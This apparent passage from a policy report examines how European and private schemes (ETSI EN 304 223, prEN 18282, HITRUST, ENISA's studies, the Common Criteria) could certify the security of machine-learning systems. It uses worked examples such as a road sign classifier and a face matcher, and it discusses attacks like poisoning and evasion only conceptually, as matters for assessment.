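The developer then describes the measures it has taken, which may concern the data (adding photographs of dirty signs), the model (training it to cope with partly hidden signs), the surrounding system (comparing the result with a map) or operation (collecting reports of misread signs). Finally, the developer has to argue that these measures are enough. If the classifier misreads 40 of 5,000 test photographs of partly covered stop signs, the error rate is 0.8%, which meets the objective. But with this sample size, the true rate could plausibly be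 slightly above 1%, so an assessor might ask for more photographs.

A failing model is less likely to pass this assessment than one based on BSI's finance catalogue. If the classifier misses its objective, the developer must argue convincingly that the remaining risk is acceptable, for example because the map catches nearly all of the mistakes. A developer who sets a very weak objective, such as a 15% error rate, will have trouble defending it after rating the potential harm as high. But the assessor has to judge these arguments while knowing the system much less well than the developer, so the quality of the writing might lead the assessor to pass a bad model or fail a good one.

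### From a British code to a European standard

ETSI's minimum list began as the British government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The government consulted on it in 2024 and published it in January 2025. In slides from the same year, Scott Cadzow, who co-wrote the ENISA study on AI standards, lists an ETSI specification that drew on this consultation. ETSI published the specification as TS 104 223 in April 2025. It contains 13 principles and 72 more detailed items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*.

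ETSI then put the text through its approval procedure for European Standards, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. It adopted the result as EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025 and announced it in January 2026. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. WiredGov, a British site that carries official announcements, reported that the UK would update its code to match.

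The standard applies to AI systems, including generative AI, but not to systems that academics build only for research. It divides the 13 principles among five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles | Example of a provision |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4: awareness of threats, secure design, risk management, human responsibility | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
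| Development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | Protect the interface that outside customers use, for example by limiting how often they can query the model |
| Deployment | 10: communication with users | Tell users how the operator will use and store their data |
| Maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 13: disposal | Securely delete data and configuration details |

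Most principles name the people mainly responsible. These may be developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who run it; or data custodians, who control the data. A company that trains a model and uses it in its own business is both a developer and an operator.

Two of the provisions show how much the requirements differ in precision. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they make available to others. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different hash. An operator who downloads a model can calculate its hash, and if it matches the published one, nobody has altered the file on the way. An assessor can check compliance in a few minutes, but the hash does not show whether the model was trained on poisoned data.

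Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". This is far closer to what a buyer wants to know, but much harder to check. ETSI does not specify which attacks, how strong they may be or how often the model may fail, so the result depends on how the assessor interprets the provision. Probably no trained model would pass if the assessor required resistance to every attack, but nearly every model would if any reasonable effort were enough.

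An agreed assessment method could settle such questions. EN 304 223 refers to another ETSI document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. But TS 104 216 was still in development when ETSI announced EN 304 223 in January 2026, according to WiredGov.

A model that does badly in security tests could still pass an assessment against EN 304 223. The standard requires developers to test every model before release as part of a security assessment, but it sets no minimum result. Several important provisions are also only recommendations, which ETSI marks with "should" instead of "shall". Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, and operators should analyse their logs for signs of drift or poisoning, but a provider that does neither can still claim to meet all the requirements.

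The standard also lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose countermeasures. This is sensible for a small company with a harmless application, but it also allows an operator to leave a known weakness in place because fixing it would cost too much.

### The draft European standard for high-risk systems

CEN and CENELEC are drafting a more specialised standard, prEN 18282, at the request of the European Commission. It is meant to help providers of high-risk AI systems comply with Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires such systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Providers of other AI systems can also use it.

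The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. The provider first describes the system's assets and the conditions it will run in, then looks for vulnerabilities and threats and decides which risks are relevant. The provider then selects measures, tests them and documents everything.

CEN-CENELEC group most of the measures by the problem they address: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components that a developer uses in training), evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. For each of these problems the provider has to consider how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, a list that comes from the Act. If someone poisons the road sign classifier's data, for example, this could mean:

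- Prevent: accept photographs only from known sources.
- Detect: look for groups of photographs with suspicious labels.
- Respond: take the affected model out of service.
- Resolve: remove the bad photographs and retrain.
- Control: make the car compare signs with a map, so that a poisoned model does less damage.

The draft has a separate part on threats to generative AI. It also covers several types of testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning, simulated evasion attacks and exercises in which a team combines different attacks. Testers have to consider how much the attacker knows about the model, which can greatly change the result. An attacker with a copy of the model can try out changes on it in private, while one who can only send queries may need thousands of them and attract attention.

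CEN-CENELEC say the document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. The chapter on testing ends with acceptance criteria, so a provider would have to decide what counts as a good enough result. But these criteria take up less than a page, which leaves little room for numerical limits for different kinds of system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft also lets a provider use another measure, as long as it can justify the change in its technical documentation.

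As a result, a model that fails the tests could probably still pass the assessment, but its provider would have to explain more than under EN 304 223. The provider would have to test the model against relevant attacks and justify any gaps. How much this helps depends on the final text and on how strictly assessors read the justifications.

The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) announced a 15 July deadline for public comments in Germany. The committee must address the comments before the draft can become a European Standard, and CEN-CENELEC warn that the text may change without notice. iTeh Standards links the draft to the AI Act but lists it as not harmonised, so providers that follow it cannot yet presume they comply with the Act. A protection profile under the Common Criteria already draws on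 the draft.

### What providers can already have certified

Providers who want a certificate sooner can use private schemes. HITRUST (2024), an American organisation that certifies information security, launched an AI security certification on 19 November 2024. It covers AI platforms and AI systems in use. A provider can add it to one of HITRUST's general security assessments or, as HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* explains, obtain it separately.

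HITRUST's certification is for companies that supply AI platforms or products, rather than those that only use them, according to the consultancy Tevora's *Building Trust in AI*. A hospital that buys an AI diagnostic system could therefore ask the supplier for a certificate but not apply for one itself. Tevora says HITRUST planned to extend its framework in 2026 to cover the risks of using AI.

An outside firm tests whether the provider has implemented the required controls. HITRUST then reviews the quality of the firm's work and handles scoring and certification centrally, according to its *Addressing the AI Security Chasm*. HITRUST's *The Cybersecurity Trust Crisis* reports that more than 100 assessment firms take part in the programme. The central review makes the process stricter in one respect than an AIC4 audit, where BSI never sees the auditor's report. HITRUST also offers an AI risk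 management assessment with 51 controls, but the Cloud Security Alliance notes that it does not lead to a certificate.

The number of companies that hold the AI certificate is harder to establish. HDAI (2026), an American company that makes predictive software for healthcare, announced in February that it holds one. HITRUST's best-known figure is that 99.62% of its certified environments have remained free of breaches, but this covers all HITRUST certificates, so it is weak evidence about the AI one. The figure also may not count the failures that matter most for a trained model, such as a bank's model letting a fraudulent payment through, because these don't necessarily involve a break-in.

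A model that makes too many mistakes could probably still get a HITRUST certificate if its provider has good controls. The assessment firm checks whether controls are in place, such as protecting the model from theft, restricting access to the training data and logging every query.

The German inspection company TÜV Saarland offers a test mark for AI applications. Its public requirements, in *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) ("tested AI application"), include monitoring the system in operation, logging important events and having procedures for evaluating its quality, safety and reliability. The monitoring must cover "relevant" aspects of performance, and the provider must keep logs for an "appropriate" time. These words leave room for judgement, so a strict inspector could refuse the mark to the fraud model with a 12% attack success rate, while a lenient one could grant it because the bank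 has a procedure for measuring the rate.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It contains 243 control objectives in 18 areas, including model security, and the association has mapped them to AIC4 and other documents. A provider can answer a questionnaire based on the matrix and publish the answers in STAR, the association's public register. The first level of STAR requires only this self-assessment. The second also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for which an outside auditor examines how the organisation manages AI.

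Anyone can look up which providers are in the register, but a first-level entry does not mean that a provider's model passed its tests. A provider could truthfully write that it regularly tests its model against evasion attacks even if the model fails most of those tests, so a customer would have to ask for the results.

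## Extending existing European schemes: ENISA's studies

Under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the European Commission can ask ENISA to draft a security certification scheme. Once the EU adopts a scheme, every member state recognises its certificates. The first, EUCC, applies the Common Criteria to IT products. Another, EUCS, would cover cloud services but has remained a draft for years. ENISA designed neither scheme for machine learning. But trained models usually reach users as software products or cloud services, so since 2023 ENISA has been studying whether existing standards and schemes could cover them.

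### AI as software

In their 2023 study for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues argue that AI is essentially software, so what applies to software can also apply to AI if someone adds guidance on how to apply it. ENISA's announcement of the study, *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, is slightly more cautious and bases the point on the software layer of AI.

The researchers mean three general standards: ISO/IEC 27001, its companion list of security controls ISO/IEC 27002, and the quality management standard ISO 9001. Many companies already use these standards, and auditors know them well. Part of the apparent gap is also a matter of vocabulary. For example, Bezombes and colleagues treat data poisoning as a form of data manipulation, which quality standards already address to some extent under that name.

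The argument applies better to some attacks than to others. It easily covers a leak of a model's parameters, because the parameters are a file, and companies know how to encrypt files and restrict access to them.

A less familiar attack uses "sponge examples", which are inputs designed to make a model compute for much longer than usual. If a normal request takes 0.1 seconds and a sponge example takes 5, then 20 sponge examples use as much computing time as 1,000 normal requests. But the operator can limit the time for each request, as with other attempts to overload a service.

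Evasion is much harder to fit into existing schemes. A paying customer can submit an altered photograph of a stop sign as a normal request. Guidance on applying ordinary security controls to AI wouldn't help much, because none of those controls tests whether the model still recognises the sign.

### The limits of the argument

Bezombes and colleagues do not think guidance would be enough, and they list several reasons.

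One difficulty is that some models are opaque. Another is that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to organisations, so the researchers suggest adding a separate analysis of each system. They mention the Common Criteria as one possible tool for this.

ENISA's studies also found that standards lacked metrics for properties such as robustness, and that test procedures for machine learning were incomplete. Without an agreed metric, two laboratories could test the same classifier differently and get results that nobody can compare.

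Traceability is another weak point. Suppose a developer buys 50,000 photographs of road signs from a supplier, who collected them from hundreds of websites. The developer makes ten altered versions of each, some darker and some rotated, and trains the classifier on all 500,000. If one of the websites is later found to have contained poisoned images, the developer has to find every version of every photograph that came from it. Bezombes and colleagues say that various standards and drafts cover traceability well but that the problem remains largely unaddressed in practice. More standards may therefore not help much unless developers record where each image came from and how it was altered.

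Finally, research on some attacks and defences was not mature enough to standardise. The researchers named evasion and poisoning, along with the checks that continuous learning would require. Results were often not comparable, so it was unclear which defences worked under which conditions. The researchers expected early standards to need regular updates, and recommended funding research and developing common benchmarks.

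ENISA also warns that incompetent assessors could pass bad AI systems and distort the market. In 2023, no standard adequately described the skills people need to audit, test or certify these systems.

Given these limits, the "AI is software" argument supports less than it first appears to. General standards can help protect the data, the computers and the model file, but most of the gaps Bezombes and colleagues find concern how the model behaves, which is also what the buyer of a road sign classifier most needs to know.

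### Narrow and broad cybersecurity

Extending a scheme to AI also requires deciding what "cybersecurity" includes. In the narrow sense that Bezombes and colleagues describe, it means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes against attacks. The broad sense adds features that make the system trustworthy, such as data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy, explainability, transparency and traceability.

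The road sign classifier might misread a stop sign because something covers part of it. If an attacker put a sticker there to fool the model, this is a failure of integrity in the narrow sense, but if snow covers it, this is a cybersecurity problem only in the broad sense. The danger to the driver is the same in both cases, and a tester might use similar photographs to investigate them.

The choice determines what a buyer could learn from a certificate. A developer might train the classifier only on photographs taken in summer, guard them carefully and test the classifier against deliberate attacks. The classifier could then deserve a narrow certificate even if it fails in winter. A broad certificate would require checking whether the training data suits the conditions in which people will use the classifier.

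Bezombes and colleagues mainly use the narrow sense, but they say its links with the broad one are too close to ignore. Staff who watch a system for malfunctions may also notice an attack, and a check for bad data may catch poisoned records. But the features can also conflict. More transparency, for instance, can make a system less secure. Issuing a broad certificate would mean settling such conflicts, and evaluators would need to know about much more than security.

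Within CEN and CENELEC, one committee deals with cybersecurity in the narrow sense and another with AI and trustworthiness. Bezombes and colleagues worried that this split would lead to different standards for the same feature, such as robustness, and recommended a unified approach.

The AI Act gives providers a reason to prefer a narrow certificate. Under the draft that Bezombes and colleagues examined, a high-risk AI system with an EU cybersecurity certificate would be presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, which include measures against poisoning and evasion where appropriate. The provider could meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight, separately.

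Even a narrow certificate would not fit the AI Act neatly. The Cybersecurity Act has three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high), which depend on the risk of the intended use. In cybersecurity, risk usually combines the likelihood of an attack with the harm it would do. The AI Act instead classifies systems by their implications for health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank's card fraud model faces attacks every day but generally isn't high-risk under the AI Act, while a diagnostic tool can be high-risk even if nobody wants to attack it. Bezombes and colleagues left open whether and how the three levels could apply.

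### The feasibility study

ENISA next studied whether it could certify AI. It discussed its first observations at a conference in Athens in May 2023, according to ENISA's *Exploring the Feasibility of EU Cybersecurity Certification in support of New Technologies* (2023). The expert groups drafting EUCC, EUCS and a scheme for 5G networks met that same week and had the study on their joint agenda.

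*European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024), which ENISA presented at the ETSI AI Conference, explains its approach in more detail. ENISA had set up an AI Thematic Group that drew on members of its existing working groups and included the Commission, member states, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC. The members knew the existing schemes well enough to judge how to extend them. ENISA did not mention machine learning researchers as a separate group, although some members may have had that background.

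The study analysed six use cases. *AI and Cybersecurity* (Pascu, 2025), a presentation by an ENISA expert, lists ways in which the cases differ, including the laws that apply, the threats, the operating environment and the kind of evaluation needed. These differences are a reason to doubt that one set of requirements could suit all AI systems.

For the risk analysis, ENISA adapted its own method for assessing the cybersecurity of a whole sector:

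1. List the assets, following ISO/IEC 27005, a standard on managing information security risks. For a clinic that develops a diagnostic tool, these might include X-rays, diagnoses, the trained model and staff accounts.
2. Describe what could go wrong. ENISA used ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to AI security threats that was still at an early stage in 2023, for scenarios such as data poisoning. It used ISO/IEC 27005 for ordinary IT threats.
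3. Rate the consequences and likelihood of each scenario, and the attack potential, which reflects how much skill, time and equipment the attacker would need.

Suppose a clinic forgets to close the account of an employee it has dismissed. The former employee could log in and change the diagnosis on 500 X-rays from "osteoporosis" to "healthy" before the clinic trains its model on them. This takes almost no skill and could harm many patients. An outsider might also try to reconstruct patients' X-rays from the model's answers, but that would take far more expertise, so the clinic should probably close the account first.

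ENISA wanted the strictness of certification to match the risk, while also considering cost, time and performance. Its method can show which attacks call for a strict evaluation, but it does not provide a test of whether a model withstands them.

### A clinic sells an osteoporosis detector

One of the six cases shows how hard it is to match certificates to the parts of an AI system. A private clinic buys access to a cloud platform for training machine learning models. It uses the platform to train a model on patients' X-rays, age, gender and body mass. The resulting tool detects osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, and the clinic sells it to other private clinics.

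According to the ETSI AI Conference slides, the tool could count as a medical device that an outside body must assess under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act would then also apply to it, but the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements, would not. The platform does not, in principle, fall under the AI Act. The clinic would therefore have most of the legal duties for the model, even though the platform's operator probably knows much more about machine learning.

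ENISA names EUCS as the certification option for AI services in the cloud. An EUCS certificate for the platform would be useful to the clinic, since it could show that the operator controls access to stored data and keeps customers' files apart. But it would leave several things unchecked:

- The labels: if the clinic's doctors record the wrong diagnosis for 300 of 10,000 X-rays, a secure platform will store the wrong diagnoses securely.
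- The detector's accuracy: if only 500 of the X-rays come from men, the detector may miss many cases in men, however well the operator runs its data centre.
- Resistance to evasion: someone might alter an X-ray so slightly that a doctor sees no difference but the detector changes its answer. Nothing on the platform needs to malfunction for this to work.
- What happens after the sale: the detector may run on the buyers' own computers, where the platform's security controls no longer protect it. The clinic may also retrain it on new X-rays.

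An AI extension to EUCS could help with some of this, for example by requiring the operator to offer customers a tool that tests their models against altered images. But the clinic could choose not to use the tool, or ignore its results, and the platform would still keep its certificate.

The certificate also wouldn't give the clinic the legal presumption described above, because the high-risk system is the detector, not the platform. The clinic would need a certificate for the detector itself. The medical device assessment might cover some of the unchecked points, but the clinic would have to work out how it relates to the AI Act. ENISA lists how these laws interact among the challenges in this case, along with retraining and the supply chain.

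### What would have to change first

By January 2025, ENISA had preliminary results. Pascu presented five prerequisites for certifying AI systems:

- AI extensions to EUCC and EUCS. EUCC would need new functional and assurance requirements, as well as protection profiles for AI products. EUCS would need "extension profiles" for AI services, an idea similar to the way AIC4 builds on C5.
- Products designed so that developers can combine different certificates, even when the parts change. ENISA calls this "dynamic composition".
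- Organisational standards that cover threats and controls specific to AI.
- Evaluation standards for AI and machine learning.
- Guidelines for assessing the risks of particular AI systems.

The osteoporosis detector shows why evaluators need to be able to combine certificates. An evaluator of the detector might have to assume that nobody tampered with the X-rays while they were on the platform. An EUCS certificate could provide evidence for this assumption, so the evaluator would not have to inspect the data centre. But someone would need to decide what happens to the detector's certificate if the platform loses its own, or if the operator replaces the software that trains the models. Combining the certificates would also provide no evidence about the labels if neither certificate covers them.

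The evaluation standards are probably the hardest item. Experts could fairly quickly write a protection profile that requires medical image classifiers to resist altered X-rays. But without an agreed way to test this, evaluators would have to invent their own methods, and a pass from one laboratory could mean much less than a pass from another.

Pascu called the results encouraging but stressed that this was a feasibility study, not a full certification scheme. The list suggests that the EU could build on EUCC and EUCS instead of starting again, but most of the work needed to evaluate a model still had to be done.

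### What became of the study

Pascu announced that ENISA would publish the study on its certification website and hold an open consultation, both in the first quarter of 2025. There is no public trace of either the finished study or the consultation.

In its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025), published in June 2025, ENISA wrote that it had concluded the assessment "for all practical purposes" and that the study proposed "actionable conclusions". A year later, the *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) listed ENISA's certification work for 2025, including a study of how EUCC relates to the Cyber Resilience Act and another on the uptake of certification, but not the AI study or its consultation. ENISA may have shared the AI study privately with the Commission and member states, but without a public version, outside experts can't check how ENISA got from its six cases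 to the five prerequisites.

The study has not visibly led to an AI scheme either. ENISA said it would draft one if the Commission issued a suitable request. The process can move quickly when the Commission is interested. ENISA also did a feasibility study on managed security services, which companies hire to monitor their networks or respond to attacks. According to ENISA, that study fed into a Commission request in 2025, and work on a scheme began the same year.

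ENISA's plans still did not include AI in October 2025. *ENISA Perspective on European Standardisation and Certification* (Malatras, 2025), a presentation by the head of the agency's certification unit, lists five requested schemes, none of which is for AI. It lists only one further topic, cryptography, as under investigation.

The two schemes that ENISA hoped to extend are in very different states. EUCC is in use. ENISA reports that 16 testing laboratories and 8 certification bodies joined the scheme in 2025, and that its website published 16 certificates. The EU amended EUCC for a second time in December 2025. ENISA's list of subjects for this amendment omits AI but includes assurance continuity, the rules for keeping a certificate valid when a product changes. These rules would matter a great deal for models that developers retrain.

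EUCS has made much less progress. Governments long debated whether it should include digital sovereignty requirements, and ENISA produced a new draft in May 2024 after the discussion changed course. In its report for 2024, ENISA considered adoption unlikely "anytime soon". Malatras described the scheme as "close to delivery" in October 2025, but ENISA wrote in its next annual report that work on it had made no progress that year. The operator of the clinic's platform therefore could not have obtained the certificate that ENISA proposed for it, but could follow the security requirements for cloud services that CEN-CENELEC adopted in 2024 to support EUCS. An AI extension profile would have to wait until EUCS is adopted.

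### The Advisory Group's opinion

In June 2025, ENISA's external Advisory Group called on the agency to develop methods for evaluating AI systems, products and services (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI*). The group argued that AI systems are not always complete, predictable or repeatable, so evaluation should be a "living system" that continues while the AI is in use.

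Under one proposal, ENISA would define minimum security standards, or baselines, for different types of AI system, organisation and application. Each baseline would come with quantifiable metrics, benchmarks and tools for checking compliance. The EU could then require an assessment before a system goes on sale, or set a minimum acceptable result.

A minimum result would be a big change from AIC4 and the newer catalogues, and separate baselines would allow different limits for different applications. But Beltrán Pardo and colleagues do not propose a specific metric or limit, so the difficult technical work would still need to be done.

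They compare their idea to Euro NCAP, the organisation that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. A private body of this kind could oversee the baselines. The comparison is helpful, but a model, unlike a car in a crash test, faces attackers who look for its weak points. A benchmark for AI would therefore need new attacks regularly.

For systems already on the market, the group suggests an authority modelled on EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. It could order changes to an AI system or restrict its sale until the provider fixes a problem. It might tell the clinic to stop selling its osteoporosis detector, for example, after researchers discover an easy way to fool it. Every AI system would need a named owner whom the authority could contact. The group also suggests standard contract clauses requiring suppliers to governments to meet the baselines and provide evidence of continued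 monitoring. Governments could use these clauses without waiting for an EU certification scheme, but they would need the baselines first.

The opinion is evidence of what some outside experts want, but it does not bind ENISA, represent its official position or show what the agency plans to do. The group is not allowed to advise ENISA on the certification framework, so it directed its proposals at "technical guidance on evaluation processes", a related activity that it considered within its remit.

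### The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act

The European Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026) lists the stalled implementation of the certification framework as one of four main problems. The Commission wants ENISA and the EU to develop schemes faster and maintain them better, but certification would remain voluntary.

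The Commission does not list AI certification among its objectives for the revision. It mentions AI as a technology that is changing the methods of attackers and defenders, and refers to a planned Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims, among other things, to increase the supply of European cloud services. This does not rule out an AI scheme, since the existing Act covers information technology products, services and processes, and ENISA based its feasibility study on that Act. If the new procedures prove faster, they could make an AI scheme easier to develop and update, but the Commission would still have to request one.

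The proposal does add a new kind of certificate for an organisation's overall "cyber posture". Companies could use it to show they comply with EU cybersecurity laws, starting with NIS 2, which applies to important sectors such as energy and health. For AI, the certificate would have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 27001, because it would cover the clinic but not its detector.

In May 2026, the revision was still a proposal. In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE called for changes to the proposal and said the new Act should make the certification framework useful.

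## Evaluating learned components under the Common Criteria

ENISA thought certification would first need, among other things, evaluation standards for machine learning, and Common Criteria specialists have begun to write some. They believe a laboratory can evaluate a learned function as a product and pass or fail it, provided the standard specifies what evidence can replace a full functional specification.

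### The precedent of random number generators

The Common Criteria already cover random number generators, even though a tester can't check their output against a right answer. If a generator works well, no one can predict its next number. Laboratories evaluate these generators using a functional requirement written for them. A note from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, *Evaluations de générateurs d'aléa selon AIS20/31 dans le schéma français*, describes the procedure. If a developer claims that a generator belongs to a recognised quality class, the developer must supply special evidence, and the laboratory carries out extra checks. ANSSI also requires at least the fourth of the standard's seven assurance levels, with additional testing.

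A learned function could have its own requirements, evidence and checks, as random number generators do. But engineers usually understand the physical noise that a generator relies on, so they can calculate how unpredictable its output should be. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a neural network recognises a face. An attacker can also choose what a camera sees, but usually has little influence over the noise in a chip.

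If the approach works, buyers will get comparable results from independent evaluations, which an AIC4 report does not offer. Persson (2024) cites this comparability as an aim of the standard in the slides *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*. A buyer could then compare two face-recognition products without interpreting two long audit reports. The developer could also submit only the learned component for evaluation.

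### The ISO/IEC 26160 project

ISO/IEC 26160 is the most direct attempt to adapt the standard. According to ISO, it will provide notes on applying existing assurance requirements to AI and on the relevant work units, which are the individual checks in the evaluators' manual. ISO also says the document "considers" functional requirements for AI in a new class of their own.

The notes would leave the existing requirements in place and explain what they mean for a trained model. For example, developers must already list the items that make up a product. A note could explain that for a trained model, this list includes the training data and the parameters. The matching work unit tells the evaluator to check the list, and a note could explain how to do this by sampling when the data consists of 10 million photographs. (These are hypothetical examples.)

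A functional class is a group of related templates on a subject such as cryptography or user identification. A new class for AI could include a template like "accept at most [number] in 10,000 comparisons between different people, under [conditions]". Developers can already write their own requirements when no template fits, but two competitors would probably word theirs differently, which would make their products harder to compare.

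The project is at an early stage. Voting on the proposal closed on 16 November 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) in its entry *ISO/IEC NP 26160*. DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* gives the project's start date as 3 February 2026. In June 2026, ISO listed it at stage 20.00, meaning the committee had registered it as a new project. Publication normally follows a committee draft, a draft for international comment and a final approval stage.

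The standard that the notes have to fit has also changed. In May 2026, ISO/IEC published new editions of the assurance requirements, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), and the evaluators' manual. The version of the EUCC regulation on EUR-Lex (2025) refers to the 2022 editions. If the notes depend on changes in the new editions, the EU may have to update its rules before laboratories can use the notes for EUCC certificates.

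In 2025, the French agency ANSSI set up a group with French testing laboratories and other organisations to develop methods for evaluating products that contain an AI model. According to *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (ICCC, 2026), a summary of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, the group uses the Common Criteria with some extensions. It has not tied its methods to particular uses or assurance levels, and it plans to seek international approval for them.

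### An illustration: evaluating a face matcher

In this invented example, a company sells a face-matching component for office doors. When an employee holds up a badge, a camera photographs the employee. The component compares this photograph with the one stored for that badge and calculates a score between 0 and 1. The door opens if the score is at least 0.7.

The evaluator begins with the functional specification. For a conventional badge reader, this could be that the door opens if the badge number is on a list and stays shut otherwise. Part of the face matcher's specification is just as simple. The matcher takes two images in a certain format, returns a score, and reports an error if it can't read a file. But nobody can state which pairs of images should score 0.7 or more.

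The developer could replace the missing part with a declared operating range and limits on errors within that range. The range might cover unmasked adults facing within 20 degrees of the camera, in light of at least 100 lux, about as bright as a dim corridor. The component must accept no more than 1 in 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people (the false match rate) and reject no more than 2 in 100 pairs of the same person (the false non-match rate).

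The developer's wording of the operating range affects which attacks the evaluation covers. If the security target assumes good lighting, the evaluator has to treat this as true, and the evaluation does not cover an attacker who removes a light bulb. It would be safer to require the component to measure the brightness and reject any photograph that is too dark. The evaluator can test that rule conventionally because it has a correct result for every level of brightness.

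Next comes test coverage. For the badge reader, the evaluator needs a few cases, such as a valid badge, an expired one and an unreadable one. For the face matcher, statistical tests would have to take their place. Suppose the true false match rate is p. The chance of seeing no false matches in n independent comparisons is:

(1 − p)^n

If a component wrongly matched different people in 1 of every 10,000 comparisons, it would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 30,000 such comparisons. So if it makes none, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. But the average could be within the limit while the rate is high in dim light or among older people. Testing each of 12 combinations of lighting and age group to the same level of confidence would take 360,000 comparisons.

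The comparisons also have to be independent. A developer can make more than 31,000 pairs from photographs of 250 people, but each person then appears in 249 of them. One person whose face the component confuses with many others could distort the result, and if the sample contains no such person, the component will look better than it is. The developer would need photographs of 60,000 people to make 30,000 fully independent pairs.

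Some tests do not require a target error rate. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* includes metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer. For example, the evaluator could brighten a photograph slightly and check that the door still opens.

BSI has tried out a small audit with numerical limits on a classifier for German traffic signs. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023), a set of slides for ENISA's 2023 conference on AI cybersecurity, describes the results. The classifier was more than 99% accurate in normal conditions. The auditors required at least 90% accuracy in heavy rain, but it recognised only 2,031 of 2,580 signs, or about 79%, and failed. Under a strong evasion attack, its accuracy fell to 21%. It met the requirement to keep training and test data separate, which the auditors checked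 in the source code.

This audit shows that evaluators can reach a clear verdict on a learned function once someone has set a limit. It doesn't show that 90% was the right limit, and a classifier that misses one sign in ten could still be dangerous in a car. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues more generally that testing alone is not enough for assurance. Even 360,000 comparisons would reveal little about how the face matcher handles faces or conditions that the test photographs don't represent.

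Configuration management is the part of the evaluation that identifies exactly what the developer has built. For conventional software, the developer gives a unique label to each version of the source code, manuals and build tools. The evaluator can then confirm that the laboratory tested the version customers will receive.

The developer of the face matcher would also need to keep data and training records, including a hash of the parameter file, the version of every dataset, and the training program and its settings. The records should also include the 0.7 threshold, since lowering it to 0.6 would let in more strangers without changing the model. Evaluators sometimes rebuild conventional software from its source code to check that they get the same file. But training the same model twice often produces slightly different parameters, so a laboratory may have to rely on the hash and the records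 instead.

The last step is the vulnerability analysis, in which the evaluator searches public sources for known flaws in the badge reader, studies its design and tries to break in. The evaluator then rates each successful attack by the effort it takes, using the evaluators' manual, which assigns points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. An attack that scores up to 9 points requires "basic" attack potential, and one that scores 14 to 19 requires "moderate" potential.

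Attack tests on the model could supply the same kind of evidence for the face matcher. The table rates three ways of getting through the door with a stolen badge. The glasses have a printed pattern that makes the face matcher mistake the wearer for the badge's owner.

| Factor | Printed photograph of the owner | Glasses designed with a stolen copy of the model | Glasses designed with a free online tool |
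|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | None: 0 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 1 (basic) | 18 (moderate) | 5 (basic) |

If the developer claims resistance to attackers with basic potential, an 18-point attack does not cause the component to fail, but the other two attacks do. The two pairs of glasses might be identical. The rating fell from 18 to 5 because someone put a tool online. A result from last year could therefore already overstate the component's resistance.

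The evaluator also has to decide how often an attack must work before it counts as successful. Suppose the glasses work in 1 attempt out of 50. That is 200 times the permitted false match rate, but most attackers would still fail, and the security guard might notice someone who tries 50 times.

### Have laboratories already evaluated learned functions?

The conference programmes of ICCC (2024) and ICCC (2025) include talks on how to evaluate a learned function, but they do not name any certified product whose evaluation covered one. Naruki Kai of Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency spoke on the subject in both years, and in 2025 Malaysia's national cybersecurity agency presented a platform for evaluating, auditing and testing AI. The summary of ICCC's 2024 *Panel Discussion* warns that current Common Criteria methods might not fully capture the security of AI systems.

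The closest existing case is probably biometric phone unlocking. The technical community for biometrics security, which also has an update in both programmes, writes Common Criteria requirements for it. These include limits on error rates, and phone makers have had products certified against them. Since face recognition on modern phones generally relies on neural networks, laboratories have very likely already passed some learned functions.

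These evaluations support the first half of the face-matching example because they show that error rates can replace a complete description of the right outputs. They are weaker evidence for other uses of AI. Researchers have measured biometric errors for decades, and everyone agrees that a phone makes a mistake when it lets in a stranger or locks out its owner. It is much harder to define a mistake for a chatbot that summarises contracts.

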